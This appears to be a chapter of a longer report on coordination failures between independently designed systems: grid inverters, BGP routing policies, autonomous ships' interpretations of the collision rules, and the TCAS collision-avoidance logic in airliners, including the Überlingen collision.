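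IEEE 2800, a 2022 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets minimum requirements for inverter-based plants on transmission grids. It is voluntary unless a grid operator or regulator adopts it. Such rules can require every plant to help control voltage or stay connected through a brief disturbance, and stronger rules of this kind would have helped in Spain. They do less to prevent oscillations. *Analysis of Phase Locked Loop Influence on the Stability* cites tests in which commercial solar inverters met grid standards but exceeded the limits on distorted current when they ran on weak grids. On Kauai, the utility's own speed requirement helped cause the oscillation.

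An inverter is *passive* if it feeds no energy into oscillations at any frequency. If every inverter and the rest of the grid were passive, no combination of makes could sustain an oscillation. A rule could require inverters to be passive, but this is hard to achieve at low frequencies, where phase-locked loops and controls that hold power constant tend to feed oscillations. The rule would therefore probably have to cover only some frequencies.

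Joint simulation deals with the rest, if owners are required to supply accurate models of their plants. The grid operator adds each new plant's model to a model of the existing grid and checks the combination before allowing the connection. Usually only the operator can do this, because manufacturers have no access to their rivals' models. It also has to repeat the check as plants change their settings. After the Iberian blackout, the panel made voluntary recommendations for grid operators to share dynamic models and for a permanent framework for exchanging data, so that investigators would not have to negotiate access after each incident.

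When a simulation or an incident exposes a fault, changing a few settings may be enough, as it was in West Murray. Making the change can still be difficult, partly because the plant that is cheapest to adjust may already be operating under an approved connection, and its owner may gain nothing from the change. The Australian rule-maker was still discussing barriers to retuning with the industry in July 2026, according to AEMC's *Workshop summary* (2026). Participants suggested that the rule-maker consider conventional generators as well as inverters.

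European companies are trying a more direct solution for high-voltage direct-current links, which carry power over long distances between converter stations. One manufacturer has usually supplied the stations at both ends and matched their controls. Networks that connect several countries and offshore wind farms would need stations from competing manufacturers to work together. InterOPERA, an EU-funded project that began in 2023, brings these manufacturers and grid operators together to agree on common requirements and test the companies' controls jointly on a simulated grid.

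## Routing policies on the Internet that never settle

Nobody can demand a model of every network on the Internet and simulate them together, as a grid operator can with power plants. The Internet consists of thousands of networks, called *autonomous systems*, run by telephone companies, universities and large firms. Neighbouring networks use a shared protocol, the *Border Gateway Protocol* (BGP), to announce which addresses they can reach.

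A BGP announcement names a block of addresses and lists the networks that traffic would cross to get there. A router discards an announcement if its own network is already on the list, because the traffic would loop. It picks one of the remaining routes to the same addresses, adds its own network to the list and announces the route to some or all of its neighbours. If that route later disappears, the router withdraws the announcement.

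BGP lets each network's owner choose its routes. Staff can give a route a *local preference*, a number that routers consider before path length, and can decline to pass a route on to a particular neighbour. These settings make up the network's *policy*, which mostly reflects what each connection costs. People write the policies and routers apply them mechanically, so the failures in this section come from fixed rules rather than learning.

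### A ring of three networks

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, asked when such policies are compatible. In their *stable paths problem*, each network on a map ranks the routes it accepts to a single destination. A solution assigns each network the highest-ranked route that its neighbours' choices make available, or no route if none is available, so no network has a reason to switch. A solution need not be the best arrangement for everyone, because each network only does as well as it can given the others' choices.

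Some sets of policies have no solution. Griffin and colleagues' example, BAD GADGET, has four networks around the destination, but *Neighbor-Specific BGP* (2009) gives a simpler version with three. Networks 1, 2 and 3 form a ring, and each has its own link to the destination. Each prefers its clockwise neighbour's direct link over its own, so 1 prefers to go through 2, 2 through 3, and 3 through 1. They accept no other routes. In the table, all three start on their own links, and one network updates at a time.

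| Update | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | Network 1 sees that 2 is direct and goes through it | via 2 | direct | direct |
| 2 | Network 2 sees that 3 is direct and goes through it | via 2 | via 3 | direct |
| 3 | Network 1 can no longer use 2's direct route | direct | via 3 | direct |
| 4 | Network 3 sees that 1 is direct and goes through it | direct | via 3 | via 1 |
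| 5 | Network 2 can no longer use 3's direct route | direct | direct | via 1 |
| 6 | Network 1 sees that 2 is direct again | via 2 | direct | via 1 |
| 7 | Network 3 can no longer use 1's direct route | via 2 | direct | direct |

The seventh update restores the arrangement that followed the first, so the cycle repeats every six updates. A different order of updates would not help, because no stable arrangement exists. In a stable arrangement, each network would go through its neighbour exactly when that neighbour used its direct route. Direct and indirect routes would then have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

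Every message in this cycle complies with BGP. Routers from different manufacturers could pass every interoperability test, interpret one another's messages correctly and still switch routes for ever. Unlike cars in a standoff, which stop, these routers keep sending updates. The updates use processing power and can cut off parts of the network while routes change.

### Two networks and two outcomes

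A ring of two networks has two stable arrangements, a case Griffin and colleagues call DISAGREE. Networks 1 and 2 each have a direct link to the destination, but each prefers to go through the other. If network 1 goes through 2 and 2 goes direct, neither can get a route it prefers. The reverse arrangement is also stable. Each network gets its first choice in one of the two, much like the two cars at the narrow gap in Section 1.

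Timing determines which arrangement they reach. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) describes what happens if both networks start with direct routes and update simultaneously. Each switches to the route through the other, finds that the other is no longer using its direct route, and switches back. They can repeat this for as long as their updates coincide. If one updates slightly earlier, the oscillation ends.

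Networks may not reach a stable arrangement even when one exists. Griffin and colleagues' NAUGHTY GADGET has exactly one but can oscillate for any length of time before reaching it. Their BAD BACKUP is stable until one link fails, which turns it into BAD GADGET.

### Why nobody can check the whole Internet

In principle, a central body could collect every network's policy and look for a solution in advance. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a solution exists is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to such a problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If 50 networks each have two possible routes, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to try.

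The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each variable becomes a DISAGREE pair, whose two stable outcomes stand for true and false. Each condition becomes a network attached to a BAD GADGET, which can settle only if at least one part of the condition holds. The whole system therefore has a stable arrangement exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such puzzles.

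This result concerns the worst case, and a program that used shortcuts might handle many real cases. The larger obstacle is that operators keep their routing policies private. There is a public registry for them, but Gao and Rexford expected many companies to withhold their policies or let the entries go out of date. Even a complete check would be valid only until the next link failed or an operator changed a policy.

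### The Gao–Rexford conditions

Gao and Rexford looked for rules that each network could follow without revealing its policy. They started from two kinds of business relationship. A *customer* pays a *provider* to carry its traffic to and from the rest of the Internet. *Peers*, usually of similar size, carry traffic between their respective customers free of charge. Their conditions are:

- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
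- It tells its customers about all its routes, but tells its peers and providers only about its own addresses and its customers' routes.
- No network is, directly or through a chain of others, its own provider.

If every network complies and keeps processing updates, routes to any destination settle, regardless of the networks' starting state or the order in which updates arrive. The destination's announcement passes to its providers, then to their providers, and so on. Because customer-provider relationships contain no cycles, customers always come before their providers in this order. A network that learns a route from a customer keeps to its customer routes, because no route from a peer or provider can outrank them. Its choice therefore depends only on customers that have already settled.

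The remaining networks have no customer route, and each settles after its providers. Their peers announce only customer routes to them, and those are already fixed, so no network has to wait for a choice that depends on its own.

The ring of three cannot satisfy these conditions. If the destination is a customer of all three networks, and each network puts customers first yet prefers the route through its neighbour, then network 2 must be a customer of 1, 3 a customer of 2, and 1 a customer of 3. Each network would then be its own indirect provider, which the conditions forbid. In DISAGREE, if the two networks are peers and the destination is a customer of both, each breaks the first condition by preferring a peer's route to a customer's.

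Griffin and colleagues found a more general condition, which is that the policies contain no *dispute wheel*, a circle of networks in which each ranks a route through the next one at least as high as a route of its own. If there is no such wheel, there is exactly one solution, the networks always reach it, and they still settle after links fail. Shortest-path routing also meets this condition, but Gao and Rexford's rules allow much more freedom. A network can rank its customer routes in any order among themselves, and likewise its peer and provider routes, for example by giving customer routes preferences of 86 to 100 and all others 75 to 85.

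Only the ban on cycles requires information about more than one network, and checking it takes little computation. A registry would need to know which networks buy service from which others, but not how any network ranks routes. In spring 2001 the Internet had at least 11,500 networks and 30,000 connections between them, and a computer can search a map of that size for cycles in time proportional to the number of networks and connections.

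Networks also have a reason to follow the rules, because they pay to send traffic through a provider but not through a customer. Gao and Rexford suggested that ordinary business practice might explain why routing had not yet diverged.

The stability results depend only on how participants rank their options, so they would also apply to learned agents whose best action depends on what others choose. The remedy is harder to transfer, because a network engineer can enter a lower number for a peer's route, but a developer has to train an agent to respect such a limit and then test whether it does.

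### Oscillations inside one network

In 2002, Griffin and colleagues said that nobody knew whether conflicts between networks' policies had caused any of the instability researchers had observed on the Internet. But engineers had seen persistent oscillations between routers belonging to the same company. *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (McPherson, Gill and colleagues, 2002) explains one such oscillation with an example in which a router compares three routes.

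Route P beats route Q because P leaves the company's network at a nearer point, at a distance of 4 rather than 5. Q beats route R for the same reason, at 5 rather than 13. But P and R come from the same neighbouring network, whose operator has asked to receive traffic at R's exit. Such requests take priority over distance, so R beats P, and each route loses to one of the others.

The router would settle on Q if it always had all three routes to compare. In a large network, though, a few central routers pass on only their current best route, to limit the number of messages. When the first central router chooses P, a second one, which learns of R from its own group, announces R because the neighbour's request favours R over P. The first router then chooses Q. The second router is closer to Q's exit than to R's, at a distance of 6 against 12, so it switches to Q and withdraws R. Without R to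 consider, the first router returns to P, and the cycle repeats.

One owner runs all these routers and can fix the fault alone. McPherson and colleagues recommend treating links between groups of routers as longer than links within a group, so that each group favours its own exits. As in the queue of identical cars in Section 3, the instability does not depend on separate development.

A recent incident involved preferences more like those in BAD GADGET. *Astragalus* (2026), a paper on automatic repair of network configurations, describes how a route began flapping after engineers added two switches. One existing switch had a setting that lowered its preference for direct routes from the new switches' group. It therefore chose an indirect route through another group and withdrew its own announcement. The paper identifies the lowered preference as a direct cause.

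### Routes that settle in the wrong place

Routing policies can also leave traffic stuck on a route that a network meant to use only as a backup. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes a network, here called A, with a main provider D and a backup provider B. B is a customer of C, and C and D are peers.

In normal operation, A marks its direct link to B as a backup. D sends its peer C a route to A, and C passes that route to B. B then has two routes to A, and because the direct one is marked as a backup, B sends traffic through C and D.

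When the link between A and D fails, D withdraws its route. B switches to the backup link and announces that route to C, which announces it to D. All traffic reaches A through the backup, as A intended. After the main link is repaired, D announces its route to C again. But C now has a route through B, a paying customer, and prefers it to the one through its peer D. C keeps the route through B, so B does not receive the restored main route. Traffic from B and C stays on the backup link until A shuts that link down while it is still in use.

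B and C are in the DISAGREE pattern. B prefers to reach A through C, and C prefers to reach A through B, so whichever route appears first stays. C follows the customer-first rule, and B breaks it only because its customer asked it to.

Gao and Rexford had proposed a rule for this situation: every network should give its lowest preference to any route that includes a backup link, even one several networks away. The rule requires networks to pass on a label that marks the route as a backup. In Griffin and Huston's example, B does not pass the label on. If it did, and C respected the label, C would return to the main route after the repair.

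With two backup providers, the repair is harder to work out. Shutting down the backup link that carries the traffic only moves the traffic to the other one, so A has to shut down both at once. Griffin and Huston point out that every policy involved may look rational to the operator that wrote it, and that no single operator has enough information to diagnose the problem. Thirteen years later, in the talk *BGP Wedgies, and how to avoid them*, Griffin (2018) still described the worst case as an unintended routing that no single group of operators knows enough to debug.

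### How often networks break the rules

Routing policies are private, so outsiders cannot directly count departures from the Gao–Rexford conditions. Not all operators seem to accept customer-first routing. A participant on the NANOG mailing list (2025), where network operators discuss their work, argued that local preference "should be considered harmful". Griffin and colleagues' result implies that routing would still be stable if every network gave up local preference and chose the shortest path.

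Routes may never settle when some networks put customers' routes first and others choose the shortest route. In one of Gao and Rexford's examples, three networks keep switching routes forever. Two of them prefer a customer's route to a peer's, while the third ranks both kinds equally and takes the shorter. The routes would settle if the third network also put customers first, or if all three considered only length.

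The closest thing to a measurement is a count of the large networks that let customers make certain requests. Many providers accept tags on a customer's announcement that change how the provider treats it. One kind of tag lowers the provider's preference for the route, as A's did in the backup example. Another stops the provider from passing the route to particular networks. *BGP Vortex* (Stöger, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that a customer can combine the two to make three connected providers switch endlessly between two routes, using three announcements that all comply with the protocol. In a later summary, also titled *BGP Vortex*, Stöger (2026) reports that 21 of the 30 largest networks support both kinds of tag.

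That figure covers all networks that could take part in such an oscillation, whether or not any have done so. The researchers estimate that triggering every possible vortex at once would affect up to 96 per cent of all networks, and that the median network would receive between 5,200 and 32,000 announcements a second instead of the usual 2.3. In a small laboratory network, one vortex delayed the spread of new routes by up to 40 seconds and interrupted communication for about 37 seconds.

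Operators were sceptical. Beecher (2025), in *mitigations for the BGP vortex attack*, called the scenario theoretically possible but highly implausible. An attacker would have to pay for connections to three specific networks just to slow routing down, and real routers would reduce the flood of messages by combining many changes into one. According to a message in the same discussion on the NANOG mailing list, similar oscillations, none of them malicious, had run almost constantly for years. If so, the Internet tolerates a good deal of routing that never settles. But this was a remark in a debate, not a measurement, and it does not distinguish oscillations caused by policy conflicts from those caused by faulty equipment.

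Griffin and colleagues noted that route flapping caused by a policy conflict looks the same as flapping caused by a defective router. Many routers can suppress unstable routes or wait between announcements, but these measures only slow an oscillation, and they can also block legitimate changes.

Stöger and colleagues propose that operators check whether their policies comply with the Gao–Rexford conditions. A provider can tell whether a customer's tag would rank that customer's route below a peer's, so it could refuse the request without learning anyone else's policy. However, refusing would stop customers like A from using the same tag to keep a backup link idle until they need it.

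## Autonomous ships and differing readings of the collision rules

Internet operators share a message format but keep their routing policies private, whereas all vessels on the high seas follow one public set of rules about who keeps clear of whom. Two ships that follow these rules can pass safely without communicating. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, published the rules in 1972 as the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs.

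The collision rules give developers of autonomous ships a ready-made convention. But the rules were written for human officers, so each developer has to turn the text into a program, and two programs can follow different interpretations of the same text. Some of these programs are hand-written and others are trained, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from simulation. The collisions described below in which the rules were at issue involved ships with human crews.

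### Who gives way

NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 4, Navigation Rules* (2022), a guide from the US ocean agency, prints the full text. When two engine-driven ships in sight of each other risk colliding, the rules distinguish three encounters:

- *Overtaking* (Rule 13): the ship coming up from behind keeps clear.
- *Head-on* (Rule 14): both ships turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side.
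- *Crossing* (Rule 15): the ship that has the other on its own starboard side keeps clear and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead.

When one ship overtakes another or their courses cross, the ship that must keep clear is the *give-way* vessel, and it must act early and substantially. The other, the *stand-on* vessel, must keep its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be.

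When two ships meet head-on, both should do the same thing, so they don't need separate roles. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), two simulated ships running the same program met head-on, produced identical control commands and complied with the rules. In a crossing, the ships have to act differently, so each must work out which role it has.

### When both ships hold their course

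Rule 13 separates overtaking from crossing at 22.5 degrees behind the *beam* (the direction straight out from a ship's side), or 112.5 degrees from the bow. When ship A approaches ship B from B's starboard side, the ships are crossing if A is less than 112.5 degrees from B's bow, and B gives way. If A is further back, A is overtaking and gives way.

| A's reading | B's reading | A's action | B's action |
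|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Crossing | Holds course | Gives way |
| Overtaking | Overtaking | Gives way | Holds course |
| Overtaking | Crossing | Gives way | Gives way |
| Crossing | Overtaking | Holds course | Holds course |

Two container ships collided in the East China Sea on 21 June 2004. *Collision between container vessels Hyundai Dominion and Sky Hope*, from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), reports that the officer on Sky Hope thought the other ship was overtaking and saw no need to act. Hyundai Dominion's officer thought the ships were crossing and expected Sky Hope to give way. Sky Hope took no avoiding action until they were 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 metres) apart. According to Marine Link's *UK MAIB* (2005), Sky Hope's officer was wrong to think the other ship was overtaking.

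Programs could disagree in the same way because they measure from different places. B knows its own heading, but A has to estimate it, perhaps from B's track over the water. If a current is pushing B sideways, its track can differ from its heading by several degrees. At 4 nautical miles, one degree corresponds to a sideways shift of only about 130 metres.

On a collision course, the other ship's bearing stays constant, so a ship that starts on the boundary remains there, and waiting does not settle the question. If A is exactly on the boundary and travels at 15 knots while B travels at 10, the distance between them shrinks at about 8 knots. From 4 nautical miles apart they have half an hour, far longer than two cars have at a narrow gap, but the angle stays the same throughout.

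Programs can also differ in whether they store their first classification of an encounter. Under Rule 13, a ship that began by overtaking must keep out of the other's way until it is past and clear, even if the angle between them changes. A program that reclassified the encounter every second from the latest angle would start treating A as a crossing ship as A drew level, while one that stored its first classification would still treat A as overtaking.

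### Doubt as a tie-break

Under Rule 13, a ship in any doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is, so ship A gives way.

The instruction for doubtful cases works only if the officer or program steering A recognizes doubt. At night, B's starboard sidelight and its sternlight meet at 112.5 degrees, the same angle that separates crossing from overtaking, and an officer on A who sees first one light and then the other as B rolls will know the case is doubtful. A program that calculates 112.4 degrees and compares it with 112.5 returns "crossing", just as it would at 60 degrees. The program implements the definition correctly, but it never reports doubt, so the instruction never takes effect.

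A safety margin would restore the guarantee that at least one ship gives way. Suppose each ship's estimate of the angle can be wrong by up to 2 degrees. B gives way if its own estimate is below 112.5 degrees, as the rule requires. A holds its course only if its estimate is below 112.5 − *m*. Both ships can then hold only if B's estimate exceeds A's by more than *m*. The two estimates can differ by at most 4 degrees, so a margin of 4 degrees prevents this.

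The drawback is that both ships sometimes give way near the line. This is usually safer than both holding course, though two ships that slow down by the same proportion at the same moment still reach the crossing point together. The margin also has to apply only to A. If B's maker treated doubtful cases as overtaking too, B would hold its course in some of them, and both ships could again hold course at once.

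### When the stand-on ship loses patience

Rule 17 allows the stand-on ship to act as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking the required action. It requires the stand-on ship to act once the two are so close that the give-way ship can no longer avoid a collision alone. If each ship's system classifies its own ship as the stand-on ship, each may therefore wait until the other has clearly failed to give way. At the example's speed of 8 knots, the distance at which Sky Hope acted would leave 90 seconds.

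Rule 17 allows the stand-on ship to act once it is "apparent" that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action, but does not define "apparent". Rule 8 asks for action in "ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and gives no figures either. An experienced officer judges these by circumstances, but a program needs numbers or a method for producing them. Suppose one company programs its ships to give way 10 minutes before the expected collision, while another programs its ships to treat a give-way ship as having failed to act if it has not turned by 15 minutes before. Both companies could defend their figures. But if a ship from the first company has to give way to one from the second, the stand-on ship turns first, and the give-way ship, which is still on time by its own settings, has to plan around a vessel that is no longer holding its course.

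The two systems would be compatible if the stand-on ship waited until 5 minutes before the predicted collision to manoeuvre. The industry needs every make of system to give way earlier than any make would stop waiting and manoeuvre as the stand-on ship. One agreed time would be enough, with give-way ships acting before it and stand-on ships waiting until after it. That time would have to vary with the kind of ship, because a loaded tanker turns more slowly than a ferry.

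### From text to program

Developers who write thresholds by hand can see and change them, but a sharp threshold creates the problem of the 112.4-degree reading. Some therefore use *fuzzy logic*, which allows a condition to be partly true. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a method that uses distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability to produce advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", with a confidence level. Low confidence could count as doubt under Rule 13.

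Other developers use optimisation. The program simulates possible courses and speeds some minutes ahead, gives each a penalty for delay, closeness to other ships and breaches of the rules, and picks the one with the lowest total. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) takes this kind of approach and notes that the rules contain few numbers, which makes their intention hard to capture in a program. Disagreements between makers then appear as different weights on the penalties. As a made-up example, suppose that holding course scores 0 for delay and 4 for closeness, while an early turn scores 3 for delay and 0.5 for closeness. If a maker weights the two equally, holding course totals 4 and turning totals 3.5, so the ship turns. If a maker counts delay double, turning totals 6.5, so the ship holds course for now.

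Some developers train a learned agent in a simulator, rewarding it for reaching the destination and penalising it for collisions and rule breaches. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules lack measurable quantities for judging whether a manoeuvre complied, so the designer of the reward has to supply them. In that paper's simulation, the other ships move predictably in straight lines. An agent trained only against such ships never meets one that gives way, or one that stops holding its course, as Rule 17 allows, when the agent fails to give way. What the agent treats as "ample time" is encoded in its trained network, and its developer can discover it only by testing.

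Many systems mix these methods. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) divides the work among several algorithms to combine their strengths. Two ships that meet may therefore differ in their numerical settings, their methods and the range at which one algorithm takes over from another.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Published tests of one developer's system against another's appear to be scarce. *A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2023) tested a single method on autonomous craft in a lake, not only in simulation, but did not test systems from two developers together.

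*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* comes somewhat closer. Its program steered a container ship or a tanker through 2,000 simulated encounters, each with one other moving vessel that the program did not control. It complied with the rules in 96 per cent of cases as the container ship and 92 per cent as the tanker. About 3 to 4 per cent of the encounters ended in a collision, and these happened when the other vessel did not react as the rules require. The test shows that a ship that follows the rules can still hit one that doesn't, but it did not measure how often two programs would collide when each follows its own defensible reading of the rules.

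The clearest case at sea involving rival products is a collision between drone boats built by Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and the other hit it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat riding up over the bow of the drifting one. The drifting boat had no role under Rule 13 that the other could misread, so a shared reading of the rule would not have helped.

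For years to come, autonomous ships will mostly meet ships whose human crews have their own habits. In an accident involving the vessels Apache and Serinah, the collision rules required Apache to give way, but its officers assumed from experience that Serinah would turn. MAIB's chief inspector concluded that nobody can take compliance with the rules for granted. A program written from the rules would predict that Apache would turn, while one trained on records of real traffic might learn the local habit and predict that Serinah would. The two programs could therefore disagree even though each accurately reflected its source.

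### The IMO code

IMO adopted its first code for autonomous ships at a committee meeting held on 13–22 May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory. The collision rules bind autonomous ships whether or not a government applies the code.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. Their navigation systems should have a means of complying with the COLREGs, and decisions to change course or speed should be timely. "Timely" is as vague as "ample time" in the COLREGs, and the Code's chapter on navigation sets no figure for either. A separate one-sentence clause on interoperability calls for compatibility with other systems and technologies but doesn't specify a test for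 it.

The government whose flag a ship flies agrees on the approval criteria with the shipowner or builder. Two governments could therefore issue valid certificates to ships that would apply the collision rules differently in the same encounter.

The code requires every ship to have a human master at all times. The master must be on board if anyone else is, but may otherwise work from a control centre on land. Crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over, and the override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

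There is often time for this in a crossing, but an operator has to notice that something is wrong. The 2025 review mentioned above warns that one remote operator may supervise several ships over a slow or degraded connection. A screen that reads "crossing, stand on" without showing any doubt gives the operator little reason to look again. Even in the 2004 collision, when both ships had crews on the bridge, neither officer alerted his captain beforehand. The code does call for information that lets operators check the system's decisions, and for logs of automated decisions that investigators can obtain. With those logs, an inquiry could at least establish how each ship had classified the encounter.

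IMO plans to make the code binding. Marine Link's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives the timetable: work on a trial phase from December 2026, development of the mandatory version in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. The trial phase would be the natural time to collect cases in which two ships applied the collision rules differently.

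### Talking it over by radio

If ships told each other what they intended, they could discover a misreading in time to correct it. Researchers have begun to explore this. *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training ships that communicate, and *Towards adaptive trajectories for mixed autonomous and human-operated ships* (2024) offers initial ideas for waters shared with human crews, such as the Kiel Fjord.

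Human officers can already talk by VHF radio, but they can still misunderstand each other. On 1 July 2017 the bulk carrier Huayang Endeavour was overtaking the tanker Seafrontier in the Dover Strait. MAIB's *Collision between bulk carrier Huayang Endeavour and oil tanker Seafrontier* (2018) found that a radio conversation had left the two crews with conflicting views of what they had agreed. According to the insurer Steamship Mutual, Seafrontier's master tried to gain room as the ships closed by turning a full circle to port, and Huayang Endeavour's bow struck the tanker's accommodation block. Nobody was hurt. Huayang Endeavour's manager afterwards changed its procedures for using VHF to avoid collisions.

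An agreement that both sides understand can still come too late. The masters of Kota Duta and Tanya Karpinskaya agreed by radio that both would turn to port, the opposite of what Rule 14 prescribes for ships meeting head-on. Japan Transport Safety Board investigators found that the ships had closed to about 600 metres, that neither master could see the other ship changing its heading, and that there was no time left to do anything else. In 2004 the crews of Hyundai Dominion and Sky Hope probably argued by radio over which rule applied. One crew also sent a text message that the other never read.

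Investigators report on conversations that came before a collision, but not on calls that cleared up a misunderstanding, so these cases can't show whether radio prevents more collisions than it causes. They do show that it can fail when the two sides remember different agreements or talk until it is too late to turn, or when a message goes unread.

Automatic messages in a fixed format would avoid the misunderstandings of speech, and airliners' collision-avoidance equipment already coordinates this way. Ships may soon have a suitable channel. *Brief* (2026), from the ship classification society ABS, reports that the committee that adopted the code also introduced the VHF Data Exchange System as an alternative to the system ships now use to broadcast their identity and position. But the makers would still have to agree on what each message commits a ship to. Otherwise their systems could interpret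 the same message differently, as the language models did when they gave opposite meanings to one lamp.

The safest use of radio is probably to announce a reading of the encounter rather than negotiate a manoeuvre. If B sends "I read you as overtaking" and A had read a crossing, A now has grounds for doubt, and Rule 13 requires it to give way. The ships don't have to agree on anything, and the outcome is one the rules already prescribe. However, B must not assume that A received the message, and should be ready to act under Rule 17 as early as it would without a radio.

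## How aircraft and competing drone operators agree to keep apart

Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 900 km/h, close a 15-kilometre gap in 30 seconds. Their crews have no time to discuss who climbs and who descends, so airliners carry equipment that chooses the manoeuvres and coordinates them by radio in a fixed format. Competing drone delivery companies keep their drones apart mainly by reserving blocks of space and time before take-off. In both cases engineers set the rules in advance, and the equipment does not learn in use.

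### How two units choose opposite manoeuvres

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without help from the ground. About once a second it queries nearby aircraft, whose radios answer automatically, and determines their distance, direction and altitude. If another aircraft is about to come too close, TCAS gives the crew a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

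When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two instructions have to be opposite. It doesn't matter which aircraft climbs as long as the other doesn't, and the units settle this in four steps:

1. Each unit works out whether climbing or descending would leave more vertical distance between the aircraft.
2. The unit that decides first sends a message that rules out one direction for the other. If it has chosen to climb, the other aircraft may not pass above.
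3. The other unit chooses from what remains, so it picks a descent.
4. If both units decide at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one on the aircraft with the lower address keeps its choice and the other switches.

The address is a 24-bit number, unique to each aircraft. It has nothing to do with the encounter, so it serves only to break ties. Both sides can see it, which gives them the shared label that the players in the lever game lacked. Under SASO's *SADC Aviation Safety Organization Regulations*, a rulebook for southern Africa, a message stops constraining the receiving unit after six seconds, or earlier if the sender cancels it.

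*Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an article on an aviation safety site, lists four makers of these systems: ACSS, Garmin, Honeywell and Rockwell Collins. Their products differ slightly, but all must meet the same certification standards and contain the same logic for avoiding collisions and coordinating. Units from rival makers therefore work together much as copies of one unit would, though pilots can choose not to follow their instructions.

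### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154M collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency. The times below come from the report's timeline and the journalist Learmount's account of the flight recorders.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
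|---|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | Flies level at 36,000 feet |
| 36 | The crew has begun to descend when its unit orders a climb, and it keeps descending | At about this time the unit orders a descent, and the crew follows it |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | Descends |
| 8 | The unit orders a steeper climb, and the crew keeps descending | Descends |
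| 0 | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

The two units had coordinated correctly, but the crews followed different conventions about whom to obey. Either convention would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed their units, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had put the controller first, the Boeing, which the controller had not told to descend, would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

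FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports BFU's finding that the international regulations on how pilots should react to these units were ambiguous and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the regulations differently. The collision also had other causes, and BFU directed its widest criticism at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, for its controller training and safety management.

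Pilots must now follow the unit even if a controller instructs otherwise, but they don't always do so. On 10 June 2011 an Airbus A319 and a small business jet came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other over Switzerland. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, the Swiss Accident Investigation Board, in its *Final Report no. 2165*, partly blamed a crew that followed its unit at first but then followed the controller.

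### Thirteen years to correct a reversal

TCAS can also reverse both aircraft's instructions during an encounter. At Überlingen, the planes could have avoided each other if TCAS had told the Boeing to climb early enough while the Tupolev kept descending. Version 7, the software in use at the time, had a reversal function, but it worked poorly when one crew ignored its instructions. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar describe this as a safety vulnerability in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*.

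There had been warnings before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed its unit and the other followed the controller. European specialists had also proposed a correction, known as CP112, but it could have improved the logic in only half the cases of the main type they had identified. This was because the tie-break rule let only the unit with the lower address start a reversal. If the crew that obeyed its unit was in the aircraft with the higher address, that unit could not reverse until the other did.

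A revised proposal, CP112E, followed in 2004. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes evaluating the new logic with a technical centre of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), building on earlier simulations they had used to find the limits of TCAS. The corrected software, version 7.1, checks whether each aircraft is moving as instructed. If one is not, the unit on the other aircraft reverses its instruction.

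Standards bodies published the specification for TCAS II version 7.1 in 2008, and a European Union regulation of 16 December 2011 made that version compulsory. Aircraft already in service had until 1 December 2015 to comply, more than thirteen years after the collision. That is a long delay for anyone who expects accidents to prompt fixes to such systems.

ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, is a test of whether units can still coordinate when they do not share the same logic. A computer worked out its decision rules in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, and the unit looks up the best action in the resulting table. Katz et al. (2025) list both ACAS X and TCAS among the solutions regulators have accepted. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, says ACAS X is fully interoperable with TCAS version 7.1 and reduces near mid-air collisions by about 20 per cent, a figure from simulation.

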